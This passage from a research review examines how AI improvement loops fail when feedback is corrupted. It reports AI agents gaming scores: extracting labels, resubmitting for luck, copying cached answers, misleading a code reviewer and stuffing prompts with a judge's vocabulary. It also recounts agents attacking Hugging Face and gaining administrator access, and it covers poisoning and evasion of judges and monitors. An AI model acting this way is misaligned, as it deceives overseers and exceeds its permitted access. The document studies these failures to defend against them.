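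The open-ended tasks gave agents more control over the evidence for their own results. In one, every model that attempted it graded itself with an evaluation it had built. This fits the idea that an evaluator is weakest when the optimizer can influence it. But the two groups of tasks also differed in other ways, including how closely their scores matched the real goal, so the tenfold gap may have several causes.

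Huang and colleagues could identify when the hacking began in 51 runs, and the median starting point was 71% of the way through. In 27 of those runs, the agent began hacking after noticing something such as exposed labels or a lax scoring rule. Checking only the early part of a run would therefore miss most of these hacks.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this did not improve their scores. OpenAI also says that by July 19, agents had gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

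### A follow-up with hidden test items

In August 2026, Anthropic published a second experiment with automated researchers, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open-weight models to behave better on ten problems, including deception, bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Like PGR, the score measured how much of a gap the training had closed, in this case the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. It combined three to five benchmarks for each problem using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

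In the first experiment, the agents had the test items and submitted predictions. The main change was that they now submitted a trained model, which a separate evaluator ran on items they never saw. An agent could no longer change its answer to a single item and see how the score moved. It still received an overall score and a score for each benchmark, so the feedback contained some information about the test, but this was much harder to turn into individual answers.

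Chen and colleagues added several other safeguards. For each problem, they kept one more benchmark entirely out of the feedback and used the operating system to block the agents' access to its data. Before an agent could train a model, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the answers of a more capable model. The evaluator scored only code that had passed this review, and any later edit required a new review. Agents also had to describe each method before they saw its results and could not change the description afterwards.

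The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. These figures are somewhat too high because each winner was the best of many scored attempts, usually about 150. But for all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents' methods also did better than those of 28 human safety researchers, although the humans could not test and revise their ideas.

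In an early test of a more consequential use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap on a simulated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. If developers come to rely on this process, hacked feedback could affect how the next generation of models behaves.

After the main runs, an AI monitor searched the agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In 10, it had created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

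Chen and colleagues do not report any label extraction, which suggests that hiding the test items worked. But two thirds of the cheating cases they did report still exploited the feedback, by taking advantage of random variation in the scores.

| Study | Setting | Rate of hacking or cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Prediction tasks with planted shortcuts | 57.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Open-ended research tasks | 30.5% |
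| Huang and colleagues | Narrower programming tasks | 2.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Safety training with hidden test items and code review | 2.4% |

These rates aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Anthropic's safeguards reduced hacking from more than half of runs to 2.4%. Prasad and colleagues counted final solutions that exploited a shortcut, whether or not the agent meant to cheat, while Chen and colleagues counted confirmed cheating in an agent's actions or written reasoning. The models and tasks also differed. Testing the same agents on the same tasks, with and without the safeguards, would provide much stronger evidence.

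The 2.4% figure also depends on how well the monitor works. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Li and colleagues found that current research agents are not good enough at locating hacks, which gives some reason to doubt AI monitors in general.

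## Contract-review prompts improved in production

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments designed to study attacks or hacking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports what went wrong during several months of using improvement loops for commercial work. Some loops rewrote prompts for AI agents that analyse contracts or check them against policy, and another rewrote the prompt of a judge that rates code. Nobody attacked these loops, but one still promoted a judge prompt with no rubric, and another deleted correct tax rules.

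### Ten test suites and twelve kinds of failure

| Work | Suites | Cases per suite | How the harness scored an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing and analysing contracts | 2 | 100 and 47 | An AI judge compared it with a written statement of what it should contain |
| Compliance review of contract clauses | 7 | 9 to 19 | Separate marks for the decision, the passage quoted and the reasoning |
| Rating code quality | 1 | 54 | Distance between the AI judge's ratings, from 1 to 5, and reference ratings |

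In the compliance suites, human reviewers had decided whether each clause broke a policy, marked the offending passage and written down their reason. An AI judge compared the agent's reasoning with the reviewer's. All the agents and judges came from one proprietary model family.

| Where the failure arose | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Judge | Overrated tidy code with serious defects; ranked trivial faults above serious ones; rejected correct explanations in different words; gave scores before reasons |
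| Harness and metrics | Replaced missing ratings with a default; crashed on an unexpected format; rejected correct but shorter quotations |
| Reference answers | Inverted labels; a test case with an absurd expected answer |
| Reward hacking | Agents read cached answers; a prompt imitated the judge's vocabulary; a judge's prompt fitted a small tuning set |

Wahi repeatedly says there are eleven failure modes but lists twelve. This looks like a counting error, and it doesn't affect the argument.

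Some of the judge's mistakes were serious. It rated a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert rated it 1 because it would run out of memory under sustained load. In a contract suite, an agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon instead.

The rule for quotations also penalised good work. It divides the number of words shared by the agent's and reviewer's quotations by the number that appear in either, and requires at least 0.5. If the reviewer marked 40 words and the agent quotes only the 18 that matter, the agent scores 18/40 = 0.45 and fails.

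### The judge that lost its rubric

In an early prototype, an optimizer rewrote the code judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced prose without the expected rating fields, so the harness's parser failed and silently entered a 3 for every quality. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the selection gate promoted the prompt.

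A judge that gives every program the same rating can do well on this measure. Suppose people rate five programs 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. A judge that rates them 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 ranks them perfectly but is off by 1.0 on average. A constant 3 is off by only 0.6, although it doesn't show which program is better. The original judge evidently did worse than a constant 3 on this measure, and a developer could have discovered that before starting the loop.

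Silent defaults are common in published benchmarks too. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) examined the scoring code of eight multiple-choice benchmarks for models that interpret images. In six of them, the code makes up an answer when it cannot find one in the model's response. One benchmark asked whether an industrial part was defective, and a model replied, "The object is a nail." The code chose "Yes" because it was the option with the most similar spelling, and marked the reply correct.

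Changing only the rule for unreadable answers moved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on identical outputs. The change made no difference for models that always answered with a clear option letter. A developer who tests the harness with a prompt that reliably produces clear answers may therefore never see the fault, but an optimizer that tries many unusual prompts has a good chance of triggering it.

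Marking every unreadable answer wrong is safer, but it can reject correct answers. Hasan and Lwowski had people read 110 responses that the parser could not handle, and 17% of them stated the correct answer in words. Similarly, in one of Wahi's loops, a revised prompt asked the agent for a list of findings, and the agent returned correct ones, but the scoring script expected a different format and crashed. A loop can avoid both errors by treating a candidate that changes the format as invalid and repairing it instead of scoring it.

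### Correct tax rules deleted to match a wrong label

The second incident also began with a default, this time in the software that turned reviewers' feedback into labels. The software looked for a particular string in each record. If the string was missing, it labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. It therefore labelled an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses as having nothing wrong with it.

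The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimizer then treated the correct report as an error and removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

Koh and colleagues produced a similar effect on purpose by falsifying SkillOpt's reference answers, but here an ordinary software bug caused it. The damage could spread beyond the mislabelled agreement, because an agent without tax rules may miss the same defect in every later contract. The size of the damage is unknown because Wahi does not say how many labels were wrong or how many violations the new prompt missed.

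Comparing the labels with the reviewers' own comments would have exposed the bug. A better judge would not have helped, since this one applied the label it was given. Held-out test cases from the same software would have had the same kind of wrong labels, so deleting the tax rules could have raised the score on them too.

### Perfect scores from cached answers

In early test runs, agents could open files in a workspace that still held the results of previous evaluations. In the run that Wahi reconstructs, the agent first worked on the contract normally. When it found the task ambiguous, it listed the files in its directory, opened the old results and copied the expected answer for the current case word for word.

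On the commercial contract suite, agents with access to the cache passed all 47 cases. Isolated agents, with no file tools and no cached results, passed 32.

| Suite | With cached answers | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 of 47 | 32 of 47 (68.1%) |
| Scope misclassification | 17 of 17 | 6 of 17 (35.3%) |
| Deliverables language | 17 of 17 | 12 of 17 (70.6%) |
| Template completeness | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
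| Co-employment risk | 19 of 19 | 15 of 19 (78.9%) |
| Policy placement | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 (88.9%) |

Some of the difference may come from the missing tools. In one tool-free baseline, four cases timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to read a reference file that the agent could no longer open. All four passed once that part of the prompt began with a stronger instruction not to try. If any of the isolated scores in the table include such timeouts, they understate what the agents could do. The gap in the policy placement suite is a single case, about as much as a score typically moved when Wahi re-ran an unchanged suite. That variation is too small to explain the larger gaps.

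These false scores would also have left the optimizer with nothing to learn from, because it learns from failed cases and an agent that copies every answer has none.

### Test cases that no honest agent can pass

A mistake in one of the contract suite's test cases revealed the copying. The case expected the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible analysis would give that answer, but the agents with access to the cache passed the case.

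Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and calls them canaries. A perfect score on a suite with a canary triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result. The developer does not need to know how the answers might leak, because the canary reveals any leak that leads an agent to copy the expected answer.

*ImpossibleBench* uses a related method for programming agents. According to *EvilGenie* (2025), the benchmark makes test cases incorrect, so an agent that passes every test must have cheated. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used these problems in experiments with 20,111 agents. Those agents can see the faulty test, so passing it shows that they were willing to break the rules, whereas the contract agents were not supposed to see the expected answer, so passing a canary suggests that they had access to it.

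Both methods can miss cheating. *EvilGenie* points out that *ImpossibleBench* may overlook agents that cheat but still fail some test. An agent that copies only some of the cached answers could also skip the canary.

A canary can also give a false alarm. In a follow-up paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi says that passing one is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating, since coincidence or an unrelated bug could have the same result. Wahi also advises keeping canaries out of the main score. Otherwise, a canary counts as a case that the agent keeps failing, and the optimizer might tell the agent to report full stops in preambles. This would make the agent worse and set off the alarm without any leak.

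### A prompt written in the judge's vocabulary

Of the four incidents, only the fourth involved a fault in the judge's own assessment. The judge of the agents' reasoning gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer exploited this by instructing the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

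The two percentages probably cover different numbers of cases. In a suite of 19 or fewer cases, 23.1% must be 3 of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15. A rise from 3 of 13 to 12 of 15 would still be large, but Wahi gives no figures for precision, which stayed the same.

The higher pass rate can also be read more favourably. According to the same paper, the judge sometimes failed correct explanations because they lacked a standard phrase. The preamble may therefore have partly made up for an overly strict judge by helping some explanations pass that were correct all along. A human reviewer would have to grade the explanations from before and after the change to settle this. Either way, the higher score did not mean the agent had become better at finding problems in contracts.

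A person who read the new prompt would probably have noticed the preamble. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on three tasks with flawed rewards and found that prompts causing frequent hacking usually described the trick plainly. Deleting those passages reduced the hacking and raised the true reward. But in most runs they had asked the optimizer to look for such tricks. They also told the model they used to clean up the prompts which trick to remove, and finding one is harder without that information.

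### Six attempts to improve the judge

Wahi also tried to fix the code judge, using 54 code directories with reference ratings. Wahi measured the original prompt in the first round and changed it in the next five.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.3% (25 of 54) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
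| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a second type of leak | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons written before the score | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of new rubric text and checks left agreement the same or slightly lower. In the sixth round, the rubric stayed the same but the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. A language model writes one token at a time, so the reasons can influence the score only if they come first.

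The final prompt matched five more directories than round 5, the worst of the six rounds, and three more than the original prompt. Only the order changed after round 5, so that comparison isolates its effect. But each round ran only once, and a low result is likely to be followed by a higher one through luck alone. The drop in mean error from 0.72 to 0.57 is better evidence, because mean error takes account of near misses as well as exact matches.

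The reference ratings are also a problem because senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories. Ratings for the other 39 came from a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average, so most of the table measures how well one model agrees with another.

This also complicates the explanation of the twelfth failure on the list. While tuning the judge on 15 directories, Wahi reached 80% agreement with human ratings, but the same prompt reached only 51.9% on all 54. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting. If the tuning set was the 15 directories that the engineers rated, the judge matched 12 of those 15 and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Different people would then have rated the tuning set and the other directories, so overfitting may explain only part of the drop. The paper elsewhere says the tuning set had 10 directories, which adds to the uncertainty.

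Other studies found that rubrics can matter. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) found that the evaluation criteria were critical to a judge's reliability, and that step-by-step reasoning added little when the criteria were clear. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges. The judge's design rarely changed accuracy, which fits the flat results of rounds 2 to 5, but detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points. Wahi had tried to correct leniency with stricter definitions, without success.

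The effect of putting reasons first may also depend on the model. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) found that the order changed the distribution of scores for some models. In the follow-up, Wahi says the six rounds do not show that rubric changes are generally ineffective or that reordering always fixes a judge's bias.

### How PROCTOR approves a change

Wahi built PROCTOR in response to these failures. It divides the work among four AI agents, and only one, the Orchestrator, can use tools, run tests or change the prompt. The Critic reads the failed training cases and diagnoses the cause but may not propose new wording. The Optimizer turns the diagnosis into a small edit, called a patch. The Teacher, another language model, reviews the patch for clarity and for signs that it is tailored to particular cases.

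The sequence begins with four mechanical checks. They reject a patch that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits (five if the Critic has called for a restructuring), or tells the agent to use files or other tools. They also reject one that breaks the prompt's required format. If the patch passes, the Teacher reviews it. If the Teacher approves, the Orchestrator applies the patch and runs the training cases again. In symbols, a patch $p$ to the current prompt $S$ stays only if

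$$M(p) = 1, \qquad T(p) = 1, \qquad R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

where $M$ is the result of the mechanical checks, $T$ is the Teacher's decision, $R$ is the pass rate on the training cases and $S \oplus p$ is the patched prompt. The Teacher cannot approve a patch that the mechanical checks have rejected, and a patch it approves still has to survive the new test run.

After a rejection, the Optimizer gets up to three attempts to revise its patch. If all of them fail, the Orchestrator restores the last good prompt. The agents under test run in a sandbox without file tools, so they can't read the cached answers.

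Running the mechanical checks first also saves money, since they cost almost nothing. In one run on the 100-case suite, it took about 15,000 tokens to diagnose failures, write the patch and review it, and about 45 million to run the test cases.

The last condition is weaker than it looks because it allows a patch that leaves the pass rate unchanged, as did the version of SkillOpt that readily accepted a planted rule. The pass rate also comes from the same cases that the Optimizer is trying to fix. In the two contract suites, an AI judge decides whether each case passes, so its errors still affect which patches are kept, despite Wahi's stated aim of demoting the judge "from oracle to advisor". The vocabulary preamble, for example, might pass every mechanical check and then raise the pass rate, in which case only the Teacher would be likely to object.

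PROCTOR holds out some cases from the agents that write and review patches, but a poor result on these only raises a warning. Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set, so none of the seven compliance suites has one. On the 100-case suite, one optimization run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the study's one defensible result on generalization. But 10.5 points is only two cases, and a repeat run can change the score by one case. The paper's specification also limits held-out sets to eight cases, and the paper doesn't explain why this one had 19.

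### The thirteen rejections

Across about 50 iterations, Wahi counts 13 occasions when PROCTOR's checks rejected or reversed a change.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| The patch replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed a canary by reading cached answers | 1 |

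The placeholder row contradicts the paper's earlier description of the same incident. The table identifies the row as the incident in the early prototype, but according to that description, the gate promoted the prompt and "only human audit caught it." Perhaps Wahi later ran the old patch through the new checks, or a similar patch appeared again, but the paper mentions neither. The canary row may have a similar problem, because it seems to describe the early runs in which the impossible case was still an accident. Without these two rows, the count is 11.

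The two patches with too many examples were probably harmless. The mechanical check allowed one example per patch, but the instructions shared by PROCTOR's agents allowed three, so the Optimizer broke a rule it had not been given.

That leaves nine bad patches that PROCTOR clearly caught. In six cases, the Teacher had approved a patch that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. GEPA and SkillOpt would also reject a patch that lowered their test score, so these six cases support re-running the tests more than they support PROCTOR's other features. Only the other three patches, which were about tool use, depended on a check specific to PROCTOR. Wahi does not report a comparison with a simpler loop or the number of bad patches that got through.

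### Failures that remain

PROCTOR cannot reliably handle a judge that treats a semicolon as a worse problem than a three-year commitment, or one that rejects a correct explanation because of its wording. Its remedy for lenient code ratings is partial, and Wahi has not measured its effect. The check for tool use searches for known phrases, so a patch could get past it by giving the same instruction in other words.

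The Teacher is itself a language model, and the text it reads is written to pass its review. When it rejects a patch, its objection is available to the Optimizer on the next attempt. A patch that passes on the third try may be better, or the Optimizer may only have learned what this Teacher accepts. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk but does not remove it.

For the code judge, Wahi proposes splitting the work among four roles. One would list the facts, two would argue for and against a high rating, and the last would decide. A confirmed memory leak would automatically cap the robustness score at 2. Nobody has tested this design, and rounds 3 and 5 had already added score caps to the judge's prompt without improving agreement. Enforcing the cap more strictly might help, but a language model would still decide whether the code has a leak.

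## Which part was weakest in each case

Evaluators failed in more of the seven cases than any other part, usually without anyone attacking them. But outsiders can reach the inputs more easily, and only one experiment replaced the scores themselves. The answer depends on what "weakest" means and whether the danger comes from an attacker or the optimizer.

| Case | Where corruption entered | Access needed | What it changed | How far it spread | Did the score reveal it? | What stopped it |
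|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimizer | Scores, or fake scores inside queries | A hijacked scoring service, or a customer account | The prompt | Every later answer | Hardly | Tags around queries, in part; no tested defence against the hijacked service |
| Skill-writing agents | Reference answers, or queries | A dataset contributor's access, or a customer account | The skill file | Later tasks with the trigger | No | On spreadsheets, limits on exact values and on the number of edits |
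| AI judges | The text under review | The ability to submit text | Verdicts, and any policy trained on them | All 100 outputs that researchers read from one policy | No, it rose | People reading outputs; for empty answers, retraining the judge |
| Reinforcement learning | Faulty verifiers, or preference labels | None for the optimizer; often thousands of labels for an attacker | The model's weights | The policy's answers in general | Only when the errors were heavy noise | Frequent checks by a trusted verifier |
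| Program search | Gaps in the scoring code | None | Programs | Descendants of the winning program | Only when it was implausibly high | Stricter scoring code; people inspecting suspicious winners |
| Automated researchers | A scoring server that leaked labels, and patterns in the test items | The agents' normal access | Predictions and training methods | The results that agents submitted | No | Disqualification, then hidden test items and code review |
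| Contract review | Wrong labels, parser defaults, cached answers and a judge's preferred vocabulary | None | Prompts | Potentially every later contract | Only through an impossible test case | Human audits and isolated test runs |

In the last five rows, an optimizer or agent could do the damage without outside help. The rows are not a fair sample, though, because researchers publish the failures they find and measure them in different ways. Wahi similarly warns against fitting a single law to studies of reward hacking, while allowing that one can compare mechanisms across them.

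### Four meanings of "weakest"

If "weakest" means easiest to reach, the input is the weakest part for an outsider, at least in a system that learns from the public. The query attack on skill-writing agents needed only an ordinary account. Luo and colleagues point out that if a system keeps each customer's skills separate, the attacker would first have to take over someone's account. An optimizer, unlike an outsider, has constant access to the evaluator as part of its job.

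Damage per corrupted item is harder to judge. In the earlier example with two candidate prompts, an attacker could flip the choice by altering one total, six reference answers or eleven tasks. The experiments don't give such a clear ranking, partly because it is unclear what counts as one item. Zhao and colleagues simulated a hijacked scoring service that falsified 500 scores and raised the peak attack success rate by 50 points over the honest run. The attacker who put fake scores inside queries wrote only 100 queries, which the loop used five times each, and raised the peak rate by 25 points. The increase was therefore 0.1 points per false score and 0.25 per hostile query. The damage is unlikely to grow in proportion to the number of items, so these figures do not prove that queries are more potent, but they also give no evidence that scores are.

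*When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* compared false answers with hostile queries in its spreadsheet test, and both attacks failed. But the hostile queries put a general version of the rule into candidate skills in all three runs and into the final skill in one, while the false answers left no such rule in any final skill. With so few runs, this is only slight evidence that hostile queries can work at least as well as false answers.

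A faulty evaluator is probably the hardest problem to detect. Rescoring a few outputs would expose a score that someone altered on its way to the optimizer, and anyone allowed to read the queries could spot a hostile one. But a faulty evaluator gives the same wrong score when it rescores an output. The inverted tax labels would have passed this check, and so would the judge that accepted empty phrases. The extra line that Luo and colleagues planted is about as hard to find, because it leaves every answer correct.

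How long the damage lasts depends more on what the loop rewrites than on where the corruption entered. In the run with the hijacked scoring service, the prompt's ban on refusals partly disappeared after another pass through the data. A planted rule in a skill file survived five more rounds of uncorrupted training, and changes to weights are even harder to undo. Restoring an old prompt removes the damage, but the loop can learn the same mistake again if the evaluator's fault remains.

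### Testing the claim

The best evidence for the claim is still the prompt-optimizer experiment, where control of the scores did far more damage than harmful queries alone. Another argument is that scoring faults affect later changes. A biased evaluator used once gives a wrong score, but in a loop its bias also determines what the optimizer tries next, which is how one wrong label led to the deletion of correct tax rules. Wahi compares this to "gradient ascent" on the evaluator's error. The evaluator may also matter more as ideas become easier to generate. Anthropic suggests that evaluating experiments, rather than coming up with them, could become the bottleneck in alignment research.

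The query-only attack is the clearest evidence against the claim, because it planted rules without corrupting the evaluator. The fake scores also count somewhat against the claim, because they arrived through the inputs.

Many of the other failures, including the missing length check, happened inside the evaluator, and the feedback then reached the optimizer intact. Nine of the twelve kinds of failure in the contract-review work arose in the judge, the harness and metrics, or the reference answers, and the other three were reward hacking. No one altered a finished score in any of the twelve. The clearest accidental failure in delivering feedback happened at Google, where a penalty for shortcuts reached a model's written reasoning by mistake.

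### Are reference answers part of the feedback?

The definition of "feedback" used so far is narrow and counts reference answers as part of the evaluator. Under that definition, the claim that feedback is the weakest link is poorly supported, because few of the documented failures began with the feedback.

Koh and colleagues use "feedback" more broadly and call their attack "reference-feedback poisoning." If reference answers count as feedback, so do the wrong tax labels and arguably the preference labels used to train reward models. The claim then has much more support, although no experiment has shown that false reference answers are more effective than the best query attack.

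An even broader definition would include the judge, the scoring code and everything else between the output and the changed candidate. It would cover most of the cases in the table, but it would also make the claim almost impossible to refute, because an optimizer changes a candidate only in response to something it receives. Every successful attack therefore has to pass through some part of this path. Even the query attack reached the optimizer through the records of the agent's work.

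A more useful version of the claim is that faults in producing a verdict cause more damage than faults in the inputs or in delivering the verdict. The seven cases support this fairly well for accidents and reward hacking, but not for attacks by outsiders.

### Why a learner cannot simply correct a bad reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked whether a learner that knows its rewards may be wrong can still work out what it should do. Their learner moves between situations, or states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. In state $s$, it observes

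$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

where $\dot R(s)$ is the true reward and $C_s$ is an unknown function that may distort it. One of their examples is an AI agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

They measure a policy by its regret, which is how much true reward it misses compared with the best policy for that environment. Their "no free lunch" theorem assumes that any true reward function and any distortion are possible. In that case, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

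$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi'} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi')$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}$ is the regret in the worst possible environment. Even the best policy can therefore only halve the worst-case regret of the worst one.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which every true reward is subtracted from 1, so 0.9 becomes 0.1. The distortion also changes, so that the learner observes the same numbers in both. The learner can't tell the two environments apart, so it acts the same way in each. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so it can't do better in one without doing equally worse in the other.

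This assumption is extreme, because it allows observed rewards to have nothing to do with true ones. A second theorem is more worrying. It limits the number of corrupt states, possibly to just two, and assumes an easy environment, where the learner can reach any state and stay there, and at least half of the states that might be corrupt have true rewards of 0.5 or more. Everitt and colleagues show that a learner can still lose almost everything in some sets of environments, even if it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the worst-case loss approaches 0.99 per step. The learner settles on whichever state looks best, and its observations can't rule out that this state is corrupt.

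In the proof by Moya and colleagues about accepted errors in training, two different truths also produce the same record. In both cases, the learner or developer needs information from another source. Everitt and colleagues show that a learner can find the true rewards if it can check each state from a place known to be safe, or if at most $q$ viewpoints are corrupt and it can check each state from more than $2q$ viewpoints. If two viewpoints are corrupt, five in total are enough, because the other three form a majority.

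The theorem requires a limit on how many judges are wrong at once, and nobody knows that limit for AI judges. A panel of them may be less independent than it looks, since the policy that wrote fake praise for its own refusals misled three different judges.

### What it costs to poison a reward

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018), another theoretical paper, studies how much an attacker must change rewards to make a learner pick one inferior option nearly every time. In a *bandit* problem, the learner repeatedly chooses among several options, such as which news article to show, and receives a random reward each time. The attacker sees each choice and can alter the reward before the learner receives it.

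An attacker can steer the learner toward an inferior option with little tampering by leaving that option's rewards alone and lowering the rewards of the others. The learner soon stops choosing options that look bad, so the attacker rarely has to act again. Raising the inferior option's rewards would take far more tampering, because the attacker would have to do it almost every round.

For UCB, a standard algorithm that favours options with high average rewards or few trials, the number of rounds spent on other options is, with high probability, at most

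$$(K-1)\left(2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\,\ln T\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of options, $T$ is the number of rounds, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards and $\Delta_0$ is a margin that the attacker chooses. With two options and $\Delta_0 = \sigma$, the limit is about 64 rounds out of a thousand, or 126 out of a million. The attacker changes rewards only in those rounds, though each change may be large.

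Later work found attacks that change the feedback less and work on more learners. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduces the total change needed over $T$ rounds to an amount that grows with $\sqrt{\log T}$. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends the attacks to every "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average regret shrinks to zero, with a total change that grows more slowly than $T$.

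*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) shows that an attacker can also mislead a learner with little manipulation by leaving the rewards alone and changing which option the system actually tries. The learner then credits an unaltered reward to the wrong option. Against UCB, the amount of manipulation needed also grows only logarithmically.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, compare poisoned rewards with a poisoned environment in reinforcement learning. Their attacker knows the environment exactly and wants the learner to adopt a chosen policy. The attacker can always achieve this by changing the rewards, but not always by changing where actions lead, because where the learner goes makes no difference if every state gives the same reward. In a simulation with four states, the reward attack always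 had a solution, but no change to the environment could make the chosen policy beat the others by more than 0.85.

This supports the claim that feedback is the more powerful channel, but it doesn't show that corrupting feedback takes a smaller change. Rakhsha and colleagues measure one attack by the change in rewards and the other by the change in probabilities, and there is no natural way to convert between these units. Their theory also assumes that the attacker already controls the channel, so it can't show which channel is easier to break into.

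### What carries over to language-model loops

The main lesson of the bandit attacks probably applies to improvement loops too, because a loop's selection gate also abandons options that look bad. An attacker might need to lower a good prompt's score only once for the loop to discard it.

The exact limits are much less useful. In a 50-step loop like the one in the prompt-optimizer experiment, the UCB formula with the same settings allows up to 37 rounds on other options, so it guarantees the attacker little. Reinforcement learning is closer to the theory because one run may grade hundreds of thousands of outputs. But both kinds of loop keep producing new candidates, while a bandit chooses from a fixed list.

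Language models also don't learn from rewards alone, so the result that poisoned rewards can always teach an attacker's chosen policy doesn't apply to them directly. GPT-4.1 may have written refusals into its prompt partly because of its safety training, and SkillOpt's instructions led its optimizer to leave out the exact cell an attacker wanted.

The biggest difference is that the theory treats rewards and the environment as separate channels. In a language-model loop, both may reach the optimizer as text in the same prompt, so someone who controls only a query can write text that looks like a score.

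### An experiment with equal budgets

To settle the comparison, several attackers would have to corrupt the same loop, each using a different channel and making the same number of changes, $k$.

| Attacker | What the attacker may change | What stays honest |
|---|---|---|
| Query writer | The text of $k$ tasks | Reference answers, scoring code and delivered scores |
| Answer-key editor | The reference answers to $k$ tasks | Task text, scoring code and delivered scores |
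| Score editor | The delivered scores for $k$ tasks | Task text, reference answers and scoring code |
| Random errors, as a control | The reference answers to $k$ random tasks | Everything else |
| No attacker, as a control | Nothing | Everything |

All three attackers should try to plant the same behaviour and have the same number of practice runs to improve their attacks. Each could divide the $k$ changes between training and validation tasks. The trigger should be something that already occurs in the data, such as questions about a particular country. The SearchQA attacker added a tag to each question as well as changing its answer, so that attack used two channels at once.

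The researchers would need to test at least two goals, because adding something to a correct answer favours the query writer, while making the agent give wrong answers favours the other two. They should also repeat the comparison with $k$ counting individual scores, because a loop may reuse one false answer many times, but a false score affects only one attempt.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model found a flaw in its judge, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. Each attacker would need many runs, because all the test tasks in a run share one final prompt or skill. Telling a 30% success rate from a 70% one takes about 24 runs per attacker, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five groups would therefore need 120 runs. One full SearchQA run by Koh and colleagues used about 6,800 model calls, so testing a single value of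 $k$ would take roughly 800,000 calls. A smaller training set would reduce this number.

The group without an attacker matters because a loop can report false progress by chance, which the researchers might otherwise blame on an attacker. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a small model rewrote its own instructions for two classification tasks. With only 16 items for choosing between versions, the loops reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points, while accuracy on held-out items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

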